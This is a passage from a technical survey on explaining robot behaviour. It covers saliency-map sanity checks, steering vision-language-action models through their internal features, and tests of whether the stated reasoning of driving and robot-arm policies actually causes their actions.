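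The formula nevertheless measures distance more than risk. Substituting Rγⁿ for Q gives P ≈ 1 + (n/2) log₁₀γ. With γ = 0.9, the value used in the experiment, each further step lowers P by 2.3 percentage points, however safe the step is. With γ = 0.99, it would lower P by 0.2 points. The discount factor is a training setting, and changing it doesn't make a corridor more dangerous. Cruz and colleagues chose the constants so that the curve would resemble the other two methods, which explains the close match in the six rooms. They then applied the formula to a simulated arm sorting six objects from camera images. It gave 59% for grabbing an object and 38% for moving left, but the count was not feasible there, so these figures had no baseline.

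The second method has a different problem. Its table of probabilities may be an accurate forecast, but the robot chooses its actions by Q-values and uses the table only to explain them.

Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, analysed ratings from 183 online participants who saw pictures and videos of robots and then read one explanation for each action. The 84 participants with little knowledge of machine learning rated explanations that used probabilities 7.56 out of 10 for usefulness and those that used Q-values 1.94. The 22 self-described experts rated them 8.36 and 7.33. However, a bare Q-value is a weak baseline. Participants also could not check whether a stated probability, such as 89.7%, was true, so the study is good evidence that the explanations are understandable but not that they are faithful.

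### Tests with randomised networks

A faithful saliency map has to depend on the network it explains. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in two ways. In the first test, they replaced an image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and recomputed the maps at each stage. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has learned nothing general about what the labels mean, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

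Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM showed no change even when every weight in the network was random. Integrated gradients and gradient × input fell in between. The signs of their entries became unrelated to the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the sizes still traced the outline of the bird in the photograph, because a picture multiplied by noise is still visible. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced very similar images.

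This could easily mislead an engineer debugging the robot's detector. A crisp outline of the person suggests that the network has found the person, but guided backpropagation might draw that outline even after a faulty update had ruined the weights. Other measures of quality don't reliably catch the problem. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, notes that the methods that failed had done well on those measures.

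Some researchers responded by modifying the methods. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) changes gradient × input so that a network trained on shuffled labels no longer yields a clear outline of the digit 3. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that left the gradients unmodified reacted to random weights. It suggests this may be because random weights make the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier, in which case a map could pass simply by getting noisier. A program that drew random dots would also pass, so the test can rule a method out but can't show that it is faithful.

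*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to object detectors, the kind of network that locates the cup. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier with built-in maps of the patches it uses, and randomising its weights changed those maps substantially. A robotics team can easily repeat the weight test, since it needs only recorded images and a copy of the network with randomised weights.

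### Tests by intervention

Randomisation tests whether a saliency map depends on the model, but not whether people draw the right conclusion from the map. Atrey and colleagues reviewed how researchers used saliency maps to explain agents that play Atari games. Only three of the 46 claims they found in 11 papers came with further experimental evidence. They then tested three claims of their own by changing the state of the game and observing the effect on the map.

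Saliency maps for Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, often highlight the area around a tunnel through the bricks. This suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels, but when Atrey and colleagues moved the same bricks sideways, the highlighted area did not reliably follow the tunnel. In Amidar, a maze game, the score display was almost as salient as the player's figure. Altering the score changed how well the agent played, by an amount that depended on the alteration, but the pattern of saliency stayed much the same. Measurements over 1,000 frames also showed no meaningful relation between an enemy's brightness on the map and its distance from the player, although closer enemies had seemed brighter to observers. Moving the enemies had almost no effect.

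Not all of these failures count against the maps. In Breakout, the network may never have learned a general concept of a tunnel, in which case the map was accurate and only the human interpretation of it was wrong. The Amidar score is stronger evidence against the maps, because the map correctly marked the score as important but its brightness gave almost no indication of how much harm changing the score would do. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are good for finding hypotheses but poor for confirming them. Their evidence comes from two games and one type of agent, though their argument doesn't rely on anything specific to Atari.

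Robots allow the same kind of test, because someone can move the chair and run the robot again. LIME on a costmap already does a version of this in software. Driving networks are harder to test on the road, but a simulator can move a pedestrian and record whether the map and the steering both respond. In *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2025) point to a survey of post-hoc methods for vision-based driving and describe adapting explanations to different users and levels of automation as an open problem. Such adaptation will be of little value if the underlying maps fail these tests. Testing what a network represents internally requires other tools, such as sparse autoencoders, which separate its activity into more readable features.

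### From one frame to a trajectory

The feedback between a robot's actions and its sensors, which the previous section described, also limits what a map of a single frame can explain. Write xₜ for what the robot observes, aₜ = π(xₜ) for its action, and xₜ₊₁ = h(xₜ, aₜ) for what the world returns. Treating both as single numbers, the effect of the present observation on the next action is

daₜ₊₁/dxₜ = π′(xₜ₊₁) · [∂h/∂x + ∂h/∂a · π′(xₜ)]

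A gradient map of the next frame contains only the first factor, π′(xₜ₊₁). A backward pass through the network cannot compute the terms ∂h/∂x and ∂h/∂a in the bracket, because they describe motors, tyres and other people.

The same steering network, with the same gradient, can keep one car in its lane and drive another off the road, because the gradient doesn't capture how the vehicle responds to steering. For example, a network might measure a car's offset x from the middle of the lane and steer by a = −2.5x. The gradient is −2.5 in every frame, which correctly indicates that the car steers back towards the middle. If the car responds fully, so that its new offset is x + a, a car that starts one metre off centre goes to −1.5, then 2.25, then about −3.4 metres, and leaves the road. If a heavier car responds half as strongly, its offset goes from 1 to −0.25 to 0.06 metres and the car settles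 down.

A surrogate tree has a similar limit. Gavriilidis and colleagues' system lets an operator ask what the boat would do if one of its state variables changed. The tree can predict the boat's next behaviour, but not where that behaviour would take the boat or what the boat would meet there. The success probabilities do take later steps into account, because the robot learns them from whole attempts at the task. But they combine all possible outcomes into one number, so a person who hears "38%" still doesn't know which later step is likely to go wrong.

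## Reading and steering the inside of vision-language-action models

Saliency maps relate a network's output to its input. Mechanistic interpretability examines the computation in between. Researchers record the numbers inside a network, work out what they represent, and change them to see what happens. Most of the techniques come from research on language models, where a researcher can check a guess about an internal number against the words the model writes. But a VLA outputs robot actions, and Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* that a result a person can recognise, such as a bowl on a stove, appears only after many correct steps. Researchers therefore have to run the robot, or a simulation of it, to check a guess.

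### Activations, directions and probes

A VLA turns the camera images and the instruction into tokens, small units that pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called its activations, written h below. In OpenVLA the list has 4,096 entries. Researchers often assume that a network represents a concept as a direction d in the space of activations, so that the more strongly the concept is present, the further h lies along d. Such a direction is called a feature, and a person or program usually gives it a label, such as "fast".

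A probe is a simple model, usually a linear one, that researchers train to predict a known fact from h. If it succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) studied five VLAs and one policy without language. The researchers gave the robots correct, empty, negated and otherwise altered instructions, and a probe on the late layers identified the category of instruction with over 99% accuracy. But when told not to do a task, π₀.₅ still completed it in 96.7% of 30 simulated runs, compared with 86.7% under the normal instruction.

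### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what a researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small second network that rewrites each h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

z = Enc(h), ĥ = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ

Here zᵢ is the strength of feature i, dᵢ is its direction, b is a constant and ĥ is the reconstruction. In its original form, training minimises

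‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Jin and colleagues drop the second term. Instead, their encoder keeps only the strongest features, 64 per token on average, and sets the rest to zero. Their dictionary for OpenVLA has 32,768 features.

An SAE can reconstruct activations accurately and still lose information the robot needs. In the middle of OpenVLA, the SAE captured 99.9% of the variance in the activations, but when Jin and colleagues fed the reconstruction back into the network, success on simulated tasks fell from 68.0% to zero. At the last layer it fell to 34.8%. π₀.₅ kept a success rate above 95% at every layer they tried. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenVLA choosing each part of an action from 256 fixed values, so that a small error can change the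 choice and the mistakes build up from step to step. When Grant and colleagues averaged π₀.₅'s activations over the 50 actions it plans at once, its success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, even though the reconstruction error was at most 5%.

An SAE also assumes that one direction is enough to represent a concept, which is doubtful for concepts like a gripper's position in three-dimensional space. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) replaces each strength zᵢ with a block of three numbers. The block's length measures how strongly the concept is present, and its position measures which version of the concept is present. The team trained these block-sparse featurizers on selected layers of three VLAs, including MolmoAct2 and π₀.₅, using about 50 million activations per layer. One block in MolmoAct2 varied with how far the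 gripper was open and which side of it the image showed. An SAE trained on the same data used a separate feature for each side.

### Steering a robot by its features

Steering tests a label by changing the feature during a run:

h′ = h + αd

If the label is "fast" and α is positive, the arm should speed up. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, did this without an SAE, since training one takes a lot of data. They used the feed-forward part of each layer, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

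FFN(x) = Σ fᵢ(x) wᵢ

Each vector wᵢ can be converted into a ranking of the words in the model's vocabulary. Häon and colleagues picked 10 or 20 vectors whose top words were about speed and set their weights fᵢ to a constant α throughout the run.

OpenVLA attempted each of ten long tasks ten times per setting in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks. The gripper moved 27.7% further on average with "fast" vectors than with "slow" ones. This figure only compares the two kinds of steering, so it doesn't show whether the "fast" vectors sped the arm up or the "slow" ones slowed it down.

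They then tested steering on a real UR5 arm running π₀-FAST. They trained the model on 75 demonstrations of carrying a toy penguin at various heights and 120 of carrying a toy seal at various speeds, without mentioning height or speed in the instructions. Over ten runs per condition, "low" steering produced the lowest paths and "slow" steering the slowest movements. Randomly chosen vectors made little difference, and adding a word such as "low" to the instruction had a weaker effect than steering. But "high" and "fast" steering produced movements much like those without steering. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already treat its normal movement as high and fast. They did not test this explanation, and unless it is correct, the labels were right for only two of the four interventions on the real arm.

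Jin and colleagues tried the same method on π₀.₅ and a Mobile ALOHA arm. They told the robot to approach "the chips" and steered it with vectors for red or yellow. Over ten runs per condition, the results overlapped with those of random vectors, while naming the colour in the instruction had a clearer effect. They used a different model and steered for a colour rather than a speed, so this was not an exact replication. It does show that the method does not always work better than a plain instruction.

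Jin and colleagues' own method starts from the robot's movements. A program finds the points where the gripper's path changes, groups similar moments from different runs (such as contact with an object or its release), and ranks every SAE feature by how sharply its activity changes at those moments. They then removed one top-ranked feature at a time and measured success in LIBERO. For comparison, they removed random features that had been active in at least one run.

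| Location of the feature | Success without edits | Top-ranked feature removed | Random feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 68.7% |
| π₀.₅, vision-language part (four layers) | about 97% | 94.2–96.0% | 95.8–96.3% |
| π₀.₅, action expert (four layers) | 96.4% | 0–15.2% | 73.0–95.7% |

In π₀.₅'s action expert, the smaller network that generates the movements, removing the most active features did as much damage as removing those tied to events. The collapse in performance therefore doesn't show that a feature represents grasping or releasing. Ranking features by their link to events was more informative in OpenVLA, where removing the event-related features lowered performance by 19 percentage points, compared with only about 4 for the most active ones.

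### Image, instruction or memorised position

Grant and colleagues counter that steering a single feature cannot distinguish a policy that looks for an object from one that moves to where the object used to be. The object and its place always occur together in the training data, so every learned feature mixes them.

They therefore transplanted whole sets of activations. They recorded a successful run of task A, then gave the robot the scene and instruction for task B and overwrote its activations with the recorded ones at every step. In simulation, π₀.₅'s actions were closer in direction to those of task A than to those of task B 99.6% of the time, excluding near-ties. The figure was 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5, but GR00T's figure drops to 6.7% when calculated from the gripper's velocity.

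On a real UR10e arm, the transplant switched π₀.₅ between putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking blocks. The arm carried out the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. Random edits of the same size produced the recorded task in 1 of 48 trials. When the recorded task's object was moved by 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials and closed on empty air or on whatever was there.

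Grant and colleagues conclude that the network stores movements tied to fixed coordinates, and that this explains why VLAs fail when someone moves an object slightly. The second conclusion goes too far, because their experiment shows that the late layers contain a particular movement, but not that the policy ignores where things are. They overwrote the last two of the action expert's 18 layers for all 50 planned actions, and on the real arm they also reused the random noise from which π₀.₅ generates its movements. This left the network almost nothing to compute from the new image. Even a policy that located every object perfectly would then return to the old position, if it had turned the object's position into a movement before those layers. Without the transplant, the arm did go to the moved object.

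The tests with altered instructions are better evidence of which input matters. With an empty instruction, π₀.₅ fell from 91.0% to 31.6% success on LIBERO tasks where the scene makes the goal fairly clear, and from 92.6% to 5.8% where it does not. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, fell only from 100% to 96.0% on the clear tasks, but from 98.0% to 12.0% on the ambiguous ones. Jin and colleagues found something similar when they gave π₀.₅ an unrelated instruction that did not involve handling objects. It still put the bowl on the stove in 9 of 30 runs. These networks seem to rely on the instruction mainly when the image does not make the goal clear. SmolVLA is an exception, as it failed all 500 runs on the clear tasks without an instruction.

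When two objects are equally reachable, the instruction matters a great deal. In the featurizer experiment, MolmoAct2 was told to pick up one of two objects and put it in a basket. At the token for the object's name, a few features were replaced with those for the other object. The robot went for the substituted object in all 60 trials and placed it in the basket in 56. With SAE features, the figures were 53 and 45. The edits used 2.3 blocks on average, compared with 2.5 SAE features, but a block contains three numbers, so the block edit was larger. A person could do as much by saying "apple" instead of "banana", but the edit helps explain the model because it identifies a small part of the network that carries the choice of object.

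### From changing the speed to explaining it

Suppose an invented arm's speed depends on two features, A and B:

speed = 10 + 2a + 5b (in centimetres per second)

During a normal run a = 4 and b = 0, so the arm moves at 18 cm/s. An engineer who has labelled B "fast" sets b to 2, and the arm speeds up to 28 cm/s, which fits the label. This shows that B can change the speed, but not that it ever does so without steering. B was inactive in the normal run and contributed nothing to the 18 cm/s. If the arm slows to 12 cm/s when it carries a full cup because a has dropped to 1, A explains the whole difference.

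The method of Häon and colleagues is open to this error, because it sets the chosen weights to a constant whether or not they were active. Jin and colleagues multiply a feature's existing strength by α instead:

h′ = h + (α − 1) zᵢdᵢ

If zᵢ is zero, nothing changes, so this edit can only reveal features that the run was already using.

A second difficulty is that steering along many directions will have some effect. If the speed is a linear function of the activations, w·h, then adding αd changes it by α(w·d), which is zero only when d is perpendicular to w. A fair test therefore compares the labelled feature with other directions at the same strength. In π₀.₅'s action expert, Jin and colleagues found that weakening the selected SAE feature cut success from 99.0% to 77.0%. An edit of equal size along a principal component, which can be computed without an SAE, cut it to 79.5%, and one along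 a random direction cut it to 89.0%. In OpenVLA, no edit of this size had a measurable effect. The SAE feature did more damage than either alternative, but not enough to single it out as the mechanism.

Removing a feature can also mislead researchers about what it does. One feature in the action expert seemed responsible for lifting a bowl, because removing it reduced the lift by 14 centimetres and made all 30 runs fail. But amplifying it by half raised the bowl by only 0.9 centimetres, and doubling it raised the bowl by only 0.6. When Jin and colleagues replaced the instruction with an unrelated one, amplifying the feature produced no lift. The feature is necessary for lifting the bowl, as many others are, but it doesn't determine how high the bowl goes. Two other features worked better as controls, raising the bowl by 6 to 7 centimetres with no failed runs. One of them came from the random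 sample, not from the ranking.

To explain the robot's speed in a particular run, an engineer would have to show that the speed feature was active in that run and that removing it changes the speed by about the expected amount while the robot otherwise behaves normally. She would also have to show that an edit of the same size elsewhere in the model does not have this effect. Finally, she would need to find what activated the feature, or the explanation would stop at "the arm was fast because its speed feature was high". None of the four studies does all of this for speed.

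### Side effects, labels and transfer

Side effects are the most immediate problem on a real robot. Jin and colleagues found that success in simulation rose from near zero to normal over a narrow range of α, so an edit that is slightly too strong can make the arm unstable. They therefore limited the strengths they tried on the Mobile ALOHA arm, but suppressing features in the model's last layer still moved the arm further from the chips it had been told to approach. Shorter edits do less damage. In 12 simulated tasks, the success rate was 16.7% when they removed a feature for the whole run and 71.1% when they removed it only for the last 30 steps. Success rates also don't capture every side effect. In OpenVLA, removing an event-related feature shifted the gripper's path by 4.5 centimetres on average even in runs that succeeded.

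Labels chosen after the fact are a harder problem, because a person who looks through thousands of features will find some that seem to match a behaviour. Häon and colleagues avoided fitting labels to results by taking them from the vocabulary before steering, but they concede that a group of vectors can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck". Jin and colleagues define events without using the SAE. Their program picks out moments from the gripper's path, then groups them by camera image, robot state and progress through the task. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on anyone's reading of a feature, which makes the selection more objective, but they acknowledge that the meaning of individual features is still unclear. The method also misses events that leave the gripper's path unchanged, such as an object slipping.

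The best test of a feature's label in these studies uses the feature to select training data rather than to steer the model. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* reports a feature in π₀.₅ that was active in 56 of 81 moments of recovery from a failed grasp and in none of 25 successful grasps. If the label "recovery" is right, the feature should also pick out the demonstrations that teach recovery. The researchers used it to search 74,604 recorded episodes, then retrained the model while ignoring the actions around the selected moments, about 1.4% of the total. They then closed the gripper by hand before a grasp and timed how long the robot took to reopen it. The paper gives two sets of figures, an increase from 3.1 to 12.9 seconds over 15 trials and one from 1.9 to 14.3 seconds over five. In the larger set, the best of four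 other ways of choosing which actions to ignore raised the time to only 5.7 seconds. The retrained robot still completed all 20 ordinary trials.

This result supports the label well and explains where the robot's habit of reopening its gripper came from, which steering cannot do. It doesn't show that the feature triggers the reopening, because the team never edited the feature during a run.

Evidence on transfer is mixed. Jin and colleagues chose features for one task, then suppressed them in both that task and another. In OpenVLA, success fell by 17.8 percentage points on the original task and 17.3 on the other, and π₀.₅ showed the same pattern. The features transfer, but they are too general to explain why the robot did one task rather than another. They are also partly a product of the SAE. When Jin and colleagues retrained it from different random starting points, at most two of the top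 five features matched. The effect of removing the top features persisted, so the network reliably depends on that region, although the way the SAE divides it into features varies. Häon and colleagues likewise report that a vector's meaning can shift between models and tasks. The object-name features worked in new scenes and with a longer instruction than the one used to find them, but the test covered only three pairs of objects.

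### Between the network and the arm

All of these findings are about the network, which is only one part of a working robot. Häon and colleagues calculated speed on the UR5 from the actions the network predicted under steering, while the arm carried out the unsteered actions, so their result describes the predicted speed rather than the arm's actual speed under steering.

The set-up of Jin and colleagues shows how much besides the network affects the robot's behaviour. The network runs on a server, and a separate client program reads the sensors and executes the actions 30 times a second. The client requests a new plan only every 50 steps, so the arm moves for about 1.7 seconds on the basis of one observation. If someone moves the chips during that time, the arm carries on towards their old position because the client has not yet requested a new plan. At the start of each run, the client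 takes five seconds to bring the arm to the first planned position. Between runs, it returns the arm to a stored resting pose without using the network.

A deployed robot may also have a controller, speed limits and safety monitors. If the invented arm is limited to 25 cm/s, the steered network still outputs 28 cm/s, but the arm moves at 25. Feature B explains the network's output, but the limit is also needed to explain the speed a bystander sees. A monitor that stops the arm when a person comes close, or a worn joint that makes the arm lag behind its commands, would also change the movement without changing any feature, at least until the network received its next observation.

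## Whether a robot's stated reasoning causes its action

Reading a VLA's activations takes special tools, and the labels those tools produce are often doubtful. Some VLAs also describe the scene and state a plan before each movement, in text anyone can read. This technique is called embodied chain of thought, after the step-by-step reasoning of language models. The robot may not be acting on this text, known as a reasoning trace, even though it reads like an explanation.

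Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, trained a driving planner that works this way. From its observation of the road, it generates four things in order:

- a scene description, covering the road, lane markings, signals and other vehicles
- a justification of two or three sentences for what the car should do
- a manoeuvre from a fixed list, with one label for speed (such as "yield") and one for direction (such as "lane keeping")
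- a trajectory of 24 waypoints, the positions the car should pass through over the next six seconds

With o for the observation, z for the trace and a for the trajectory, the policy is

π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) · π(a | z, o)

The last factor contains both z and o, so the network has its own text trace and the image available when it computes the trajectory. The trace can therefore influence the trajectory, which a log written afterwards could not. But the network could also compute the trajectory from the image alone.

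Early evidence suggested that a robot's stated reasoning affects its actions. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) recounts a test from the work that introduced embodied chain of thought. When human feedback was used to rewrite a robot's reasoning once per run, success on the hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80%.

### The fallen tree

Foutter and colleagues distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the robot's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the policy selects its action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. For instance, learning to write scene descriptions might teach a network to detect pedestrians, even if it doesn't use the descriptions when it drives.

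In one example, a fallen tree blocks the car's lane. The car's reasoning trace records that the next lane is clear and the centreline is dashed, and the car changes lanes. If the tree caused the lane change, the car should stay in its lane when someone removes the tree from the image. If the car still changes lanes, something else caused it to do so.

This test catches only some unfaithful policies. For example, two hypothetical planners might both write "change lanes" whenever the image shows a tree in the road. Planner A then follows its text, while planner B ignores the text and steers by the image.

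| Situation | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|
| Tree in the image, text left alone | Changes lanes | Changes lanes |
| Tree removed, text left alone | Stays in lane | Stays in lane |
| Tree in the image, text overwritten with "keep lane" | Stays in lane | Changes lanes |

Removing the tree from the image changes the text and the trajectory together in both planners. Only overwriting the text while keeping the image unchanged distinguishes the two planners.

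Planner B's explanation is arguably still true, since the tree did make it change lanes, and a text can describe an action correctly without causing it. But planner B's text and steering agree only because both respond to the tree, and in an unfamiliar scene they may not match. A passenger also can't change the steering by correcting the text.

### A chain from observation to action

Foutter and colleagues turn this idea into a formula. Let z₁ be the scene description, z₂ the justification and z₃ the manoeuvre. In a faithful policy, each step depends only on the one before:

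π(a, z | o) = p(z₁ | o) · p(z₂ | z₁) · p(z₃ | z₂) · p(a | z₃)

The image now affects the trajectory only through the text. Foutter and colleagues call a policy mechanistically faithful if it behaves this way when someone overwrites a step. For the manoeuvre, the condition is

p(a | do(z₃ = z′), o, z₁, z₂) = p(a | z′)

where do(z₃ = z′) means that a researcher sets the manoeuvre to z′ instead of letting the policy choose it. If the researcher replaces "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car should plan a right turn, whatever the image would otherwise have led it to do. After a change to an earlier step, the policy first writes the remaining steps again.

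The formula is too strict if taken literally. The fixed list allows fewer than a hundred combinations of speed and direction, and "lane keeping" doesn't specify where the lane bends, so any useful planner has to consult the image again to place 24 waypoints. It is more reasonable to require that the text determine which manoeuvre the car makes, and that the image affect only how the car carries it out.

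Overwriting steps is impractical as a training objective, so Foutter and colleagues substitute a condition that they can check on finished traces. R(u, v) is 1 if v is consistent in meaning with u, and 0 otherwise:

F = R(o, z₁) · R(z₁, z₂) · R(z₂, z₃) · R(z₃, a) · R(z₂, a)

F is 1 only if all five checks succeed. They call this behavioural faithfulness and argue that it is necessary but not sufficient for mechanistic faithfulness. For example, Planner B passes every check because it describes the tree correctly, gives a sensible justification, names the matching manoeuvre and changes lanes. But its waypoints came straight from the image, so its trace is a rationalisation.

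The argument that consistency is necessary is also incomplete, because it assumes that each step follows sensibly from the last. Suppose a planner misclassifies a shadow as a stopped van, outputs "stopped van ahead", and swerves because of that text. The trace gives the true reason for the swerve, which an accident investigator would want, but it fails the first check because there was no van. F therefore partly measures whether the policy perceives the road correctly, as well as whether the trace gives the policy's reasons.

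### Rewarding consistent traces

Foutter and colleagues first looked at whether better driving comes with better reasoning. They compared two checkpoints, or saved versions, of Alpamayo, Nvidia's family of driving VLAs. One had learned from annotated demonstrations, and the other had undergone further reinforcement learning. For each of 200 validation samples, an annotator read both reasoning traces and judged whether they differed in substance and whether they fitted the scene.

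The trajectory's sideways error fell most reliably when the newer checkpoint had the better trace. But it also fell in cases where both traces were equally poor, and in some where the older trace was better. When the two traces were similar, errors along the direction of travel fell about equally whether or not the reasoning fitted the scene. Foutter and colleagues reasonably call the link inconclusive. The network may have learned to carry out the same plan more accurately, so better trajectories with unchanged text don't prove that it bypasses the text.

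They then trained a critic, Pinocchio, to estimate the probability that each of the five checks succeeds. They used 40,000 traces, some deliberately corrupted, with labels from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a sample of 100 traces, Gemini's labels matched the majority label of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check. Pinocchio reached a balanced accuracy of 87% on 250 held-out examples. Contrary to the formula, they instructed Gemini to compare the justification with the camera image and ignore the scene description, so the labels don't test the link from z₁ to z₂.

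During reinforcement learning, the planner's reward combined trajectory accuracy, correct formatting and the sum of the logarithms of Pinocchio's five probabilities. Using logarithms means that a single bad step lowers the reward sharply. If all five probabilities are 0.9, their logarithms add up to about −0.5, but if one of them drops to 0.01, the sum falls to about −5.0.

The team trained on about 100,000 driving scenarios from the United States and tested on about 20,000 from Germany:

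| Training after the demonstrations | Trajectory error | Traces that pass all five checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.12 | 27.7% |
| Reward for trajectory accuracy | 4.17 | 43.4% |
| Reward for agreement with an expert trace | 4.28 | 57.5% |
| ADE-Swap | 4.20 | 43.9% |
| Reward that includes Pinocchio | 4.32 | 61.4% |

The paper's headline faithfulness gains of 4% and 18% are percentage-point differences between the last row and the rewards for expert agreement and trajectory accuracy, respectively. On American data, the lead over the expert-agreement reward shrank to 2.4 points. That reward also produced scene descriptions that fitted the image more often, while Pinocchio was better at matching the trajectory to the text. Gemini both labelled Pinocchio's training data and scored the results, so some of the gain may come from the planner learning Gemini's preferences.

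ADE-Swap deserves more attention than it gets in the paper. It rewards a planner when its trajectory becomes less probable after someone swaps its reasoning for text that implies a different manoeuvre. This is close to the definition of mechanistic faithfulness, yet planners trained with it produced traces that were hardly more consistent than those from planners trained with the reward for trajectory accuracy. The reward may not have made the planner depend on its text, or the consistency score may not have detected that dependence. Overwriting each trained planner's text would show which explanation is right, but Foutter and colleagues define that test without using it to evaluate their models.

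Their last experiment is closer to the fallen-tree example. They used Gemini to add a hazard, such as a fire or a fallen cyclist, to 66 German scenes and compared each planner's output before and after. The Pinocchio-trained planner reacted with matching text and trajectory in 7.6% of scenes, and Alpamayo 1.5 did so in 4.6%. The reported 1.6-fold improvement is therefore about five scenes against three.

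When trajectory and text were scored separately, the Pinocchio-trained planner's trajectory reacted appropriately in 31.8% of scenes, but its text clearly identified the hazard and an intention to react in only 18.2%. So in at least nine scenes, the trajectory responded to something that the text didn't properly report. This is consistent with information reaching the waypoints directly from the image, although an oddly painted image could also have disturbed the trajectory. None of the planners controlled a moving car in these tests, so the results don't show how errors would build up on the road.

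### Overwriting the text

Other researchers have changed the reasoning text and measured what the robot does. The basic method, described in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), is to replace the model's reasoning with a fixed passage while keeping the images, instruction and network the same. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) combines such edits with removing relevant objects from the image.

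In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that whether stated reasoning causes the action depends on the model. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's stated reasoning was to accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green, although the car's own left-turn arrow was yellow. When the researchers replaced this reasoning with text about the yellow arrow, the model planned to stop, and its trajectory error fell from 8.83 to 2.02 metres.

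To correct traces automatically, the researchers trained a second network to estimate, word by word, whether a trace would turn out correct. When the estimate is low, their program shifts the policy's choice of the next word without changing its weights. This raised the share of correct traces from 75.9% to 90.0%, as judged by another AI model. In 300 simulated clips that had been difficult for Alpamayo, collisions fell from 46 to 32. The program changed only the text, so the text must have affected the driving.

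The size of that effect is less certain. Over all 888 clips, the fall in collisions was not statistically significant. Choosing the best of four complete traces also improved the reasoning to 85.9% correct but left collisions in the difficult clips unchanged. Karnik and colleagues report that corrected traces contained more than twice as many statements about braking, and the total slowing after those statements rose from 8.4 to 24.0 metres per second. If the second total covers all 6,066 statements in the corrected runs, the average slowing after each was only 0.004 metres per second.

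By contrast, DeepThinkVLA, a policy for a robot arm, succeeded about as often whatever reasoning it was given. Over the same 100 simulated episodes, it succeeded 86 times with its own reasoning, 89 with correct reasoning, 90 with gibberish and 91 with no reasoning, and these differences could be due to chance. Editing the text changed the gripper's commands in about a fifth of the edited steps, but the changes had no clear relation to what the new text meant.

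In a larger set of runs, the gripper moved as stated after only 9.0% of the intentions to grasp or release. It moved the opposite way after 14.9% and moved no more than two millimetres after the rest. The 9.0% probably understates how often the arm follows its plan, because each check covers only the next ten actions, and an arm that has stated it will grasp a cup may still be approaching it when the check ends. The movements in the opposite direction are harder to explain this way.

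Trinh and colleagues got a much larger effect from the same model. They gave DeepThinkVLA instructions that named the wrong object, but replaced its reasoning with the reasoning it produces when given the correct instruction. This raised its success rate by 47.8 percentage points compared with letting it reason from the wrong instruction, and all ten tasks improved. The success rate was still 38.0 points lower than with a correct instruction.

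The two results are compatible. Trinh and colleagues chose tasks that share one scene, so the image doesn't reveal the goal, and after they changed the instruction, only the reasoning still named the right goal. In the tests by Karnik and colleagues, the instruction was correct, and the policy could often get the goal from it. This resembles the finding in the previous section that VLAs rely on the instruction mainly when the image leaves the goal open. A single score for a model's faithfulness can therefore mislead, because the same text may determine the action in one situation and be redundant in another.

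### Checking the movement against the plan

A robot can also state the right plan and then fail to carry it out. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that their robot-arm policy's written plans were always correct on familiar tasks, and that most failures came from the movements. Their method, SEAL, compares the written plan with the movements before the arm carries them out.

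After the policy writes the next step of its plan, such as "pick up the soup", SEAL samples up to ten action sequences from the policy. A simulator predicts how each would end. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, uses the first image of the episode, the predicted final image and the plan to judge whether the sequence achieves the step. The robot executes the first sequence that passes.

On familiar tasks in the LIBERO simulator, SEAL succeeded in 94% to 97% of trials. On new combinations of familiar skills, it outperformed earlier methods by up to 15%. Changes of viewpoint and background sharply lowered every method's success rate, but SEAL still succeeded in 45% of trials, over 17 percentage points more than the next best method. With ten candidates, SEAL's inference took 347 milliseconds, and the main bottleneck was waiting for GPT-4o's verdicts.

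These figures come from a favourable setting, because SEAL made its predictions with copies of the simulator it was tested in. A real robot would need a learned model of the world or a detailed digital copy of its surroundings, and errors in either could lead SEAL to approve a bad movement. GPT-4o also misjudges fine contact between gripper and object, and SEAL can't help if all ten candidates are wrong.

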